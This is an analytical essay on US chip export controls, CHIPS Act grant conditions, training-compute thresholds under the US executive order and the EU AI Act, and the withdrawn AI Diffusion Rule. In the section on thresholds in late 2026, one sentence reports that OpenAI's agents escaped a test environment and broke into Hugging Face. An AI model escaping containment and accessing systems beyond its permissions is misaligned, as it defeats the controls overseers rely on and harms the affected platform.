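A plant making 22-nanometre chips with flat transistors therefore falls outside the export rules for advanced plants, yet a grant recipient cannot expand it by more than 5%. Some companies asked NIST to follow the export rules and treat every chip with flat transistors as legacy, but it declined. It also kept silicon carbide chips on its sensitive list, although companies pointed out that these have wide commercial uses and that some face no comparable export control.

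The condition has two weaknesses as a security measure. It applies only to companies that take the money, and the penalty is limited to roughly the size of the award. If a company with a $500 million grant could earn $800 million more by expanding in China, it would still come out ahead after repaying the grant. Someone who breaks export control law, by contrast, risks prison. NIST conceded that recovering a grant might also make a company less willing or able to finish the American plant it was subsidized to build, but thought this unlikely because companies rarely abandon factories after paying the high fixed costs.

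The tax credit carries a similar restriction, but its ten years start when the new equipment enters service. If a company received a grant in 2024 and opened its plant in 2028, the grant restriction would end in 2034 and the tax credit restriction in 2038. A commenter asked NIST to align the two periods, but Congress had set the grant period in the act.

### What total processing performance measures

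The October 2022 rule covered chips and the means of making them. Companies needed a licence to supply American equipment to China's most advanced chip plants, and Americans needed one to help those plants. The rule also applied to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, which was essential because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the AI chips that Nvidia designs in California.

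An AI chip needed a licence only if it met two tests. It had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Companies complained that the first test relied on the word "operations", which BIS had not defined. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the revision of October 2023, a more precise measure replaced it, called total processing performance:

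TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-add operations per second × bit length

A multiply-add, the basic step in running a neural network, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chip makers count this as two operations, hence the 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Longer numbers take more work, so multiplying by the bit length allows a fair comparison between chips that calculate at different precisions.

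Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when the first rule took effect, can perform 156 trillion multiply-adds a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip performs twice as many operations on them. With ordinary 32-bit numbers the result is only 624, but the rule uses the highest one. The A100's successor, the H100, has a TPP of about 15,800.

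### Why slightly weaker chips got through

The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a manufacturer could avoid it by selling a chip that failed one. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It later sold a similarly modified H100 as the H800.

The speed of these links matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips, which must keep sharing their results. But slower links reduce performance less than the specification suggests. If each step of training takes 90 milliseconds of calculation and 10 milliseconds of waiting for data, cutting the link speed by a third raises the wait to 15 milliseconds, so the whole step takes 105 milliseconds instead of 100, or 5% longer. Good engineers can recover part of that loss by letting the chip calculate while data is in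 transit.

BIS reached a similar view, writing in the 2023 revision that certain chips outside the first rule were nearly as capable for training AI models. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, name Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 as strong Chinese models trained on chips the controls allowed. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train the model on which it built R1. These cases show that the first limits let very useful chips through, but not that the controls had no effect, since nobody knows what the same companies would have trained with an unlimited supply of H100s.

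### The revision of October 2023

BIS dropped the link-speed test from the chip limits, so a TPP of 4,800 became enough on its own to require a licence, and the A800 and H800 now needed one. In one reply to a commenter, the agency wrote that it was keeping the test, but the published limits do not contain it.

BIS also expected buyers to switch to larger numbers of smaller chips, so it added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, below the 4,800 threshold, but the same density. The revised rule also requires a licence for a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so both halves would need one.

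For a middle group of data-centre chips, and for the most powerful gaming chips, companies could instead notify BIS and wait 25 days to see whether it objected. The data-centre group started at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below the TPP threshold in the first test and the density threshold in the second. The H20 became the subject of a new dispute in 2025.

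BIS made two further changes because of reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, though it expected to approve most applications for those countries, and it applied the requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. It did not settle whether Chinese customers could rent computing power from foreign cloud companies, and asked the industry for comments.

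BIS kept the structure of the 2022 rule and closed the gaps that companies had found, which Howlett and Rayner would call patching. Nvidia then designed a chip to fit the new limits. Each round also raised compliance costs, although BIS had meant to simplify the rule.

### The revenue argument

Since the first export control rule, chip companies have objected that sales in China help pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. Controls that cut those sales may therefore weaken the lead that the CHIPS Act pays to restore.

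The objection also has a basis in export control law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the government is supposed to use controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy, and to avoid harming the country's technological leadership. When commenters raised this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that it valued trade with China and had kept the controls narrow, but that economic concerns could not deter it from protecting national security. It also described the controls and the CHIPS Act as two parts of one policy, which restricts key technologies and promotes American and allied leadership. In Rogge and Reichardt's terms, this is a claim of strong consistency, but BIS did not estimate how much the controls hinder the aims of the CHIPS Act.

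The best evidence on the cost comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied the older kind of control, which restricts sales to named Chinese organisations and which the Commerce Department used against SenseTime and Megvii in 2019. They collected the names of 732 such organisations by hand and used a database of business relationships to identify their American suppliers. They compared each supplier, from three years before a listing to three years after it, with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China. Tariffs and swings in the chip market should therefore have affected both groups about equally.

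The losses were large:

- An affected supplier's shares fell by about 2.5% more than expected in the 20 days after a listing. That is 857 million dollars for the average company and about 130 billion for all 156 suppliers in this part of the study.
- Its revenue fell by 8.6% and its workforce by 6.6% compared with similar companies.
- Banks gave it smaller term loans, at higher interest rates and for shorter periods.

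Suppliers also withdrew from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended those relationships 50 to 75% more often than comparable companies and won far fewer new Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues think suppliers feared future controls or resale by unlisted customers to listed ones. Within three years, the suppliers had not made up for these losses by gaining customers at home or in allied countries. The listed Chinese companies adapted better, mainly by finding new suppliers within China.

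The 130 billion dollar fall in share value is not directly comparable with the 39 billion dollars in factory grants, because it reflects investors' estimate of all future losses. The affected companies also include many that do not make chips, and the listings date from 2010 to 2022, so the study provides little direct evidence about the performance limits of 2022 and 2023.

The study strongly supports the first step of the revenue argument, that controls reduce sales. It does not test the next step, that lost sales reduce research, since research spending is not among its main outcomes. Affected companies cut jobs, but their capital spending, the nearest measure to research spending, did not fall significantly, at least for three years.

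Crosignani and colleagues suggest pairing export controls with policies that raise domestic demand for the restricted products, and see the CHIPS Act as a step in that direction. The act raises demand only indirectly, because it subsidizes building factories rather than buying chips. It helps makers of chip-making machines, which can sell to the new American plants, more than chip designers that have lost Chinese customers.

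In a later paper, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli find that mutual fund managers react to the controls too, by selling shares of companies that export to China. If that makes it harder for those companies to raise money, the controls could work against the subsidies in another way.

### When demand outruns supply

Defenders of the controls reply that a company loses nothing when it can sell every chip it makes to someone else. Nvidia's accounts support them, at least for the first years (figures in billions of dollars, from its annual reports):

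| Financial year ending in January | Total revenue | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 (21%) | 7.3 |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 10.3 (17%) | 8.7 |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 17.1 (13%) | 12.9 |

China's share of Nvidia's sales fell, but revenue from China nearly tripled, and revenue from the rest of the world grew more than fivefold. Nvidia's research spending rose by about three-quarters. When BIS tightened the rule in October 2023, Nvidia told investors that it expected no meaningful effect in the near term because of worldwide demand. At the time, it could not get enough chips from TSMC to satisfy its customers, so chips that did not go to China went to buyers in other countries. The controls therefore changed who received the chips much more than how many Nvidia sold.

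That answer depends on the shortage and on how much a company relies on AI. The suppliers in the New York study, mostly makers of electronics and industrial machinery, found no such replacement. Even for Nvidia, the table cannot show what happens once supply catches up or Chinese customers get used to domestic chips. BIS acknowledged this risk in 2023, when it wrote that the controls might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers.

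China retaliated against the export controls with restrictions of its own, as one commenter on the first rule had warned it might. In May 2023 the Chinese government barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. That August it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chip makers use. Micron later received a CHIPS award of more than 6 billion dollars, so the US government was subsidising a company that had lost sales in the dispute over US export controls.

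### The allies' machines

American controls on chip-making equipment could not achieve much alone, because Chinese plants could buy machines from the Dutch company ASML and several Japanese companies instead. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. The Dutch government had held back exports of these machines to China since 2019, but ASML could still sell China the previous generation.

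Governments usually align such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member countries agree on lists of sensitive goods. BIS wrote in 2023 that it would submit its new controls there. But the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so Washington also negotiated directly with Japan and the Netherlands. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands extended its controls to ASML's more advanced second-tier machines that September. Neither country's rules named China.

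China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, as Chinese chip makers used the delay to stock up on machines that were still legal and expand their production of older chips. More broadly, the New York study found that when BIS listed a Chinese company, its existing suppliers outside the United States tended to gain revenue, especially those in countries allied with Washington.

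American equipment makers also kept selling to China in these years. China accounted for 27% of Applied Materials' sales in its 2023 financial year and 37% in 2024. These sales support the subsidies' goal by helping to pay for American research, but they also help China build the legacy chip capacity that NIST feared could destabilise the world market and undercut new American factories.

### Korean plants in China

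The subsidy and the controls overlapped most directly for Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers. Samsung makes storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and storage chips in Dalian. Much of that production was advanced enough to fall under the October 2022 rule, so the plants would have needed a licence for each shipment of American machines and parts. Both companies also wanted CHIPS money for factories they were planning in the United States.

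BIS first gave the plants permission to keep receiving equipment for one year. In October 2023 it made this permission open-ended by adding them to its list of "validated end users", approved customers that can receive specified goods without individual licences. TSMC obtained similar treatment for its plant in Nanjing.

The grant condition left the Korean companies some room as well. South Korea's government had asked Washington to double the 5% limit on expansion. NIST refused, but it dropped its proposal to count added equipment towards the limit, and the final rule counted only growth that came from new physical space. A company could therefore replace old machines with better ones inside an existing hall. The export rules did restrict machines, but the companies' open-ended permission let them modernise their Chinese plants without breaking either set of rules. In December 2024 the Commerce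 Department awarded Samsung about 4.7 billion dollars and SK Hynix 458 million.

In August 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would withdraw the permissions at the end of the year. It intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. The grant agreements still allowed a 5% expansion and newer machines, but the companies could no longer count on American equipment for either. At the end of December the government replaced the open-ended permissions with approvals for 2026 only.

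Yearly approval gives Washington more control over each plant, but it makes the overall policy less credible in Rogge and Reichardt's sense. Samsung and SK Hynix had agreed to ten years of limits in China while they held an export permission with no end date. Foreign companies negotiating future American grants will know that yearly approvals replaced that permission.

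## 2023 and 2024: safety rules adopt computing power as their trigger

Two weeks after BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that also based its rules on computation. The chip rules measured how fast a chip can calculate, while the order counted the operations a developer had used to train a model. That December, EU negotiators put a similar count into the AI Act. Safety duties now depended on computing power, which governments were also subsidising and restricting.

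### Reports to Washington

Under the order, which appears in the *Federal Register* (2023), the Commerce Secretary had 90 days to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". These are broad models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts to make biological weapons. A company that was developing one, or intended to, had to tell the government:

- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from attack;
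- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and how they guarded them;
- how the model performed in "red-team" tests, in which people try to make it do harm, and what the company had done to make it safer.

No company needed approval to train or release a model, and models did not have to meet any standard. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

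The value of the reports depended partly on how much the government invested in the science of testing. NIST was to write guidance for the tests and work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation on places to run them. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report whatever tests they had already run on a few named dangers.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). The order may never have covered a finished model, since Grok 3, one of the first that outside estimates put above 10^26 operations, was not released by xAI until that February. The government received some reports but kept them confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they changed anything.

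### Europe's presumption of risk

The AI Act puts its most demanding duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. A model belongs in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to judge in advance, the law presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

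Article 55 of the EU AI Act then requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, which may be before training begins. The developer can argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the tier. It can also place a model below the threshold in the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

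| Rule | Line | Consequence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, most models | 10^26 training operations | Reports to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| US order, biological models | 10^23 training operations | The same reports | Revoked January 2025 |
| US order, clusters | 10^20 operations a second | Report of location and capacity | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 training operations | Model probably counts as general-purpose, with documentation and copyright duties | In use |
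| AI Act | 10^25 training operations | Presumption of systemic risk | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |

### Why regulators count operations

Aviation regulators can estimate risk from past accidents and known failures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that advanced AI has no such record and therefore recommends computing power as a practical but indirect substitute.

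Gupta and Reddie trace how computing power came to look like a plausible one-number summary of an AI model's capability. Researchers at Baidu and later OpenAI found that models improve fairly predictably as developers increase their size, their training data and the computing power used to train them. The security scholar Ben Buchanan then argued that computing power was the input the United States could best control, because few places make advanced chips. The Commerce Department was already used to writing and enforcing numerical limits because of the chip controls.

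Compute is also easy to count. For many large language models, the Commission's guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of training operations, P the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the line. The developer chooses P and D before training starts, so it knows early whether the model will cross the line.

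*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the same two reasons and adds that companies running data centres can check a developer's figure. The threshold also applied to few developers at first. When the EU's negotiators chose 10^25, outside estimates put only a handful of models above it, including OpenAI's GPT-4. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts this as a major advantage, because the burden falls on only a few companies, once or twice a year each.

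The chip and safety rules use related but not interchangeable measures of computing power. TPP adjusts for bit length, whereas the Commission counts every operation equally. By the Commission's count, an H100 would therefore reach 10^25 operations twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

### What chip records can reveal

The Commission also accepts an estimate from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

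N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the number of operations each chip can perform a second, and U the share of that speed the developer achieves. A regulator who knows how many chips a company holds can therefore work out the largest training run it could have completed in a given time. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% use, a company with fewer than about 800 of them could not reach 10^25 operations in a year. Sales and licence records could thus rule out most companies.

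The American thresholds fitted together in the same way. A cluster of 100,000 H100s just meets the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations a second, and at 40% use it would pass the training threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Officials who knew of such clusters would know where to look for the largest training runs.

The order would also have helped the export controls by showing officials who was using controlled computing power, a positive interaction in Rogge and Reichardt's sense. BIS could require licences for chips leaving the country, but a foreign company might rent the same chips in an American data centre. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' very large training runs, including those arranged through resellers. The department proposed such a rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when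 Trump revoked the order.

However, chip records reveal little about how a cluster's capacity is used. The same cluster can train one model with more than 10^25 operations or ten models with a tenth as many each. Export licences do not cover sales inside the United States, and the Commission has no comparable record of American chips in American data centres, so it relies mainly on developers to notify it. No regulator has publicly reported using chip records to find an undeclared training run.

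### A month on a public cluster

The link between chips and safety duties can also work against compute subsidies. Suppose a government lends a small laboratory 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and the laboratory achieves 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

At this rate, a training run reaches 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A model trained for four weeks would count as an ordinary general-purpose model, while one trained for a day or so longer would be presumed to belong in the same tier as OpenAI's and Google's. Reaching the American threshold would take 290 days.

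Some European public supercomputers are large enough for such a run, although they normally divide their time among many projects. A laboratory with 1,000 chips would need 290 days to reach the EU threshold, so ordinary academic awards create no conflict. Conflict arises only with the largest awards, which governments make when they want a domestic developer to catch up with the leaders.

When such a laboratory crosses the line, it takes on the four new duties and also loses the open-source exemption, which excuses developers from some of the paperwork if they publish their models under a free and open-source licence. This matters because publicly funded groups often release their models openly. The duties fall on whoever puts the model on the market. In a consortium that is usually the coordinator, so a university that leads a joint project could become responsible for the whole model. A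 group that trains a model only for research may avoid the duties under the act's research exemption.

A laboratory can also enter the tier by modifying someone else's model. The European Commission treats the laboratory as the new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original is in the top tier and its compute can't be known or estimated, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations. The 10,000 chips would pass that limit in less than ten days. In 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications were this large, but it expected the number to grow.

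At an assumed price of 2 dollars per chip per hour, the 29-day run is worth about 14 million dollars, but the laboratory receives this subsidy as machine time. It still needs cash to pay the security engineers and testers who carry out its safety duties. A government could help by adding money for safety work to the largest awards. The Commission does not count operations used for evaluations and red-teaming towards the threshold, so the laboratory can do more testing without moving closer to it.

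It could also stop training early. Using 15 trillion tokens instead of 20 would keep the 100-billion-parameter model below 10^25, though the model would be somewhat worse. The threshold is also imprecise because the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may have used 1.04 × 10^25. There is no public evidence that a subsidised laboratory has cut a run short to stay below the threshold, so the conflict remains hypothetical for now.

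### What smaller firms get

The AI Act gives small firms some relief, but little of it applies to this tier. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, and the progress reports expected under it are supposed to reflect a company's size. In July 2025 the Commission also promised "particular consideration" to providers that had not yet put a systemic-risk model on the market.

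The EU AI Act's lower fines for small firms don't apply to general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up text of the act after that year's revision, shows that small firms pay at most the lower of two ceilings, a fixed sum or a share of turnover. The revision extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps" for most breaches. But the lower ceiling applies only to fines under Article 99, which deals mainly with AI systems and their uses. *Article 101* caps fines for general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

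A company with a turnover of 10 million euros would face a maximum fine of 300,000 euros under most of Article 99. Under Article 101 the maximum would be 15 million euros, or a year and a half of sales. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to demand that much, but the company cannot count on a lower maximum.

Contesting the classification may be the most valuable relief. The tier is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, and that standard rises as the leaders improve, while the 10^25 presumption stays fixed unless amended. A laboratory that barely crosses the threshold in late 2026 is probably far behind the leaders and has a good argument, but it must still assemble the evidence and comply in the meantime.

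### Is training compute a good proxy for danger?

Gupta and Reddie use the phrase "LLM Mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute behind it. They offer small systems as counterexamples. Ukrainian forces use models with millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. Software trained on *Zhousidun*, a Chinese-origin dataset, learns to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such systems can be deadly even though their training compute is far below 10^25 operations.

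These examples are a stronger objection to chip controls, which are meant to limit military AI, than to the EU's tier, which covers only general-purpose models in an act that excludes purely military uses. The American order had also set a lower threshold for biological models, which can be small but dangerous. Gupta and Reddie's stronger argument is that Washington never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so the number became the goal and officials could move it without showing that the danger had changed. They add that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small laboratories, so the thresholds would favour the firms they are meant to regulate.

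Another problem is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains this and cites the researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted". If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, an ability that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would take 4 × 10^24 in 2025 and about 1.3 × 10^24 in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 models would be just as dangerous but would not trigger the presumption.

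Meanwhile, cheaper and more plentiful chips let more developers pass 10^25 operations with models that are no longer exceptional. Whether the threshold is now too high or too low therefore depends on its purpose. It should fall over time if it is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger, but rise if it is meant to cover only the leading models, as the act's definition suggests.

Compute spent after training is a further gap. A company can have a model generate 100 answers to a hard question and keep the best one. This uses 100 times as much computing power per question, and often gives better results, without adding anything to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to this kind of use, known as inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to build a highly capable model while staying below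 a threshold. The Commission's guidelines already count some of them:

| Route | Does it count towards the EU threshold? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model with extra training | Yes, if the original developer does it; another firm becomes responsible only if it uses more than a third of the original compute |
| Reusing or enlarging parts of trained models | Yes, including the compute that trained the reused parts |
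| Distillation, training a small model on a larger one's answers | Partly: generating non-public answers counts, training the larger model does not |
| Heavy use of compute when answering questions | No |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that training compute also predicts harm poorly because it leaves out how many people use a model and for what. A model that millions of people rely on for medical questions may do more damage than a larger one used only in a laboratory.

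### The case for a first filter

Most defenders of thresholds accept these criticisms but reply that regulators should use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against using compute alone, and *Beyond Training* still recommends it as a "pre-screen". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that regulators can measure compute reliably but it may be a poor guide to risk, while figures on how people use a model may be a better guide but are hard to collect. It suggests that combining compute with test results may work better than using either alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also discusses thresholds based on a company's revenue or spending.

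On paper, the AI Act uses its computing threshold as a first filter. Developers can seek an exemption for harmless models above it, and the Commission can add dangerous models below it. The exemption process is more likely to work, because developers of harmless models have every reason to ask for a review. No one has the same incentive to report a dangerous model below the threshold, so the Commission and its scientific panel have to find such models themselves. Having a threshold makes it easy to neglect that search.

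### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU's threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, with the text as of 27 July 2026. That summer's revision postponed other parts of the act but not the duties that the threshold triggers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The unchanged threshold is an example of the drift that Howlett and Rayner describe.

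The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months. Its internal priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the conflict in the 10,000-chip example, since the laboratory would need 290 days to reach it. It would also exempt models more capable than those that worried the negotiators in 2023, unless the Commission designated them individually.

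The US government has turned from compute to tests of ability. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 was published in the *Federal Register* as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order uses classified tests of a model's hacking skills to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order creates no licensing requirement. Tests of ability measure danger more directly than a count of operations, but they require a model to test, and a company cannot calculate the result of a classified test while planning a training run.

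The threshold of 10^26 operations survives in state laws, including California's. A developer can easily count its own operations, but outsiders often cannot check the result. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Public information does not settle whether the internal model mainly responsible exceeded the threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* and related commentary. The institute also expects models trained below the threshold to overtake today's best ones soon. It recommends that California make large developers report incidents involving any of their models, regardless of training compute.

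## January to May 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which used both measures of computing power. It capped the chip performance, measured in TPP, that most countries could import, and restricted exports of the most advanced models, identified by a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Earlier chip controls had mainly concerned China and a few dozen other countries, but this rule applied worldwide.

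Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The caps therefore never stopped a shipment, and claims about their effects, by both supporters and critics, are forecasts.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and sorted destinations into three groups.

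- **Partners.** Companies based in 18 allied or friendly places, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Germany, could keep buying without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to buyers outside the group.
- **Embargoed countries.** For China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, BIS kept its strict rules and presumed that it would refuse a licence.
- **Everyone else.** Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts this group at about 120 countries. Each could import up to 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027, the equivalent of 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. India and Malta had the same allowance.

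Buyers in the capped countries had several routes, which the table gives in chips equivalent to the H100.

| Buyer | Allowance | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any company with a small order | About 1,700 a year | Buyer certifies that it is within the limit |
| Ordinary large buyer | Licences until the country reaches 50,000 | Firm purchase order |
| The same, if its government has an agreement with Washington | Licences until the country reaches 100,000 | Government commits itself to protecting the chips |
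| Approved "national" operator | 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027, in each country | US security standards and an agreement between the governments |
| Approved "universal" operator, based in the US or a partner country | 7% of its worldwide computing power in any one capped country, 25% in all of them | US security standards; American companies keep at least half at home |

Small orders and orders from approved operators did not count towards a country's cap, so a subsidy that helped a Portuguese university buy 500 chips would have worked as before. The cap would have cancelled a subsidy's effect, as a fixed carbon cap does, only where large buyers without approval were competing for the same 50,000 chips.

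The limits were also tighter for newer chips, because BIS counted performance rather than the number of chips. Nvidia's next chip, the B200, has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country that bought only B200s would have reached its cap at about 22,000 chips.

### The first control on model weights

BIS also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It would normally refuse licences for exports outside the partner countries. The agency argued that a theft could be irreversible, because a thief can copy weights instantly and more easily remove the model's safeguards. The control also covered models trained on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi, since BIS claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology.

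Companies in partner countries could store such weights almost anywhere outside the embargoed group if they met security conditions. The rule controlled only possession of the weights, so customers everywhere could still use the models over the internet.

BIS exempted open models because it judged that their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download for free. The AI Safety Institute, a government testing body within NIST, and the Energy Department were to help make that comparison, so the export control depended on publicly funded research into testing.

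This meant that the control's lower limit, unlike the EU's 10^25 threshold, would rise automatically as technology spread. It also meant that a Chinese developer could loosen an American control by publishing a strong model. DeepSeek released R1 openly a week after BIS issued the rule, although BIS had just written that the best open models trailed the best closed ones.

### One licence for several aims

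BIS wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, keep the largest training clusters in the United States and partner countries, and spread American security practices abroad. BIS wrote that the caps would limit diversion and encourage buyers to qualify as approved operators. A low cap thus gave a company in Malaysia or Poland a reason to adopt American standards.

Those standards were detailed. An approved operator had to:

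- pass a yearly outside audit against US federal cybersecurity controls;
- have guards on patrol around the clock, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and no windows in the server area;
- screen staff for past work for the Chinese government or military;
- report to BIS twice a year on the chips it held;
- make sure that nobody used the chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

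BIS set the national operators' allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the leading models to need. It published allowances for each quarter through 2027 so that companies could plan. The agreements with foreign governments would add clean energy as a goal, alongside export controls and technology security, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

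The White House also wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", and the cap put this goal in conflict with security. Lowering the cap would push more operators towards the security standards, but it would also reduce sales of American chips to everyone who did not qualify. This conflict existed even though BIS could adjust the caps, the operators' conditions and the weights threshold separately, as Tinbergen's rule requires.

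### A divided single market

Ten of the 18 partners were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 member states, including Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece, had caps. BIS said it chose partners based on their measures against diversion and how far their companies would use AI to serve shared security interests, but it did not publish an assessment of each country.

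A German company can send a server to Poland as freely as within Germany, but under the rule, sending it to a Polish company would have breached the terms of the German buyer's certificate unless BIS agreed. A Polish company could still have rented computing power in Germany for most purposes, but not to train a closed model above the 10^26 threshold. A French operator with universal approval could have built in Poland under one worldwide authorisation, while a Polish competitor would have needed a national approval and an agreement between the Polish and US governments.

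The split also affected the EU's shared computing projects. By March 2025 the EU had chosen 13 sites for its "AI factories", publicly funded computing centres for researchers and start-ups, and six of them were in capped states. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its members buy supercomputers together, has its headquarters in Luxembourg, which was also capped. The partners' exemption depended on the location of the owner's headquarters as well as that of the machine. Read literally, the rule would have required a licence for a new machine that EuroHPC owned in Finland, a partner country, though BIS would have applied a presumption of approval.

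The rule would have been a bigger problem for the planned gigafactories. In February 2025 the Commission said each would have about 100,000 of the latest chips. If those were B200s, they would total 3.6 billion TPP, more than four times a country's cap and more than twice the doubled cap. A gigafactory in Poland would have needed an operator with national approval, and even that operator's allowance would not have been large enough until the last quarter of 2026. Even if European taxpayers had paid for the building, the US government would have decided whether it could be filled with chips, and on what security terms.

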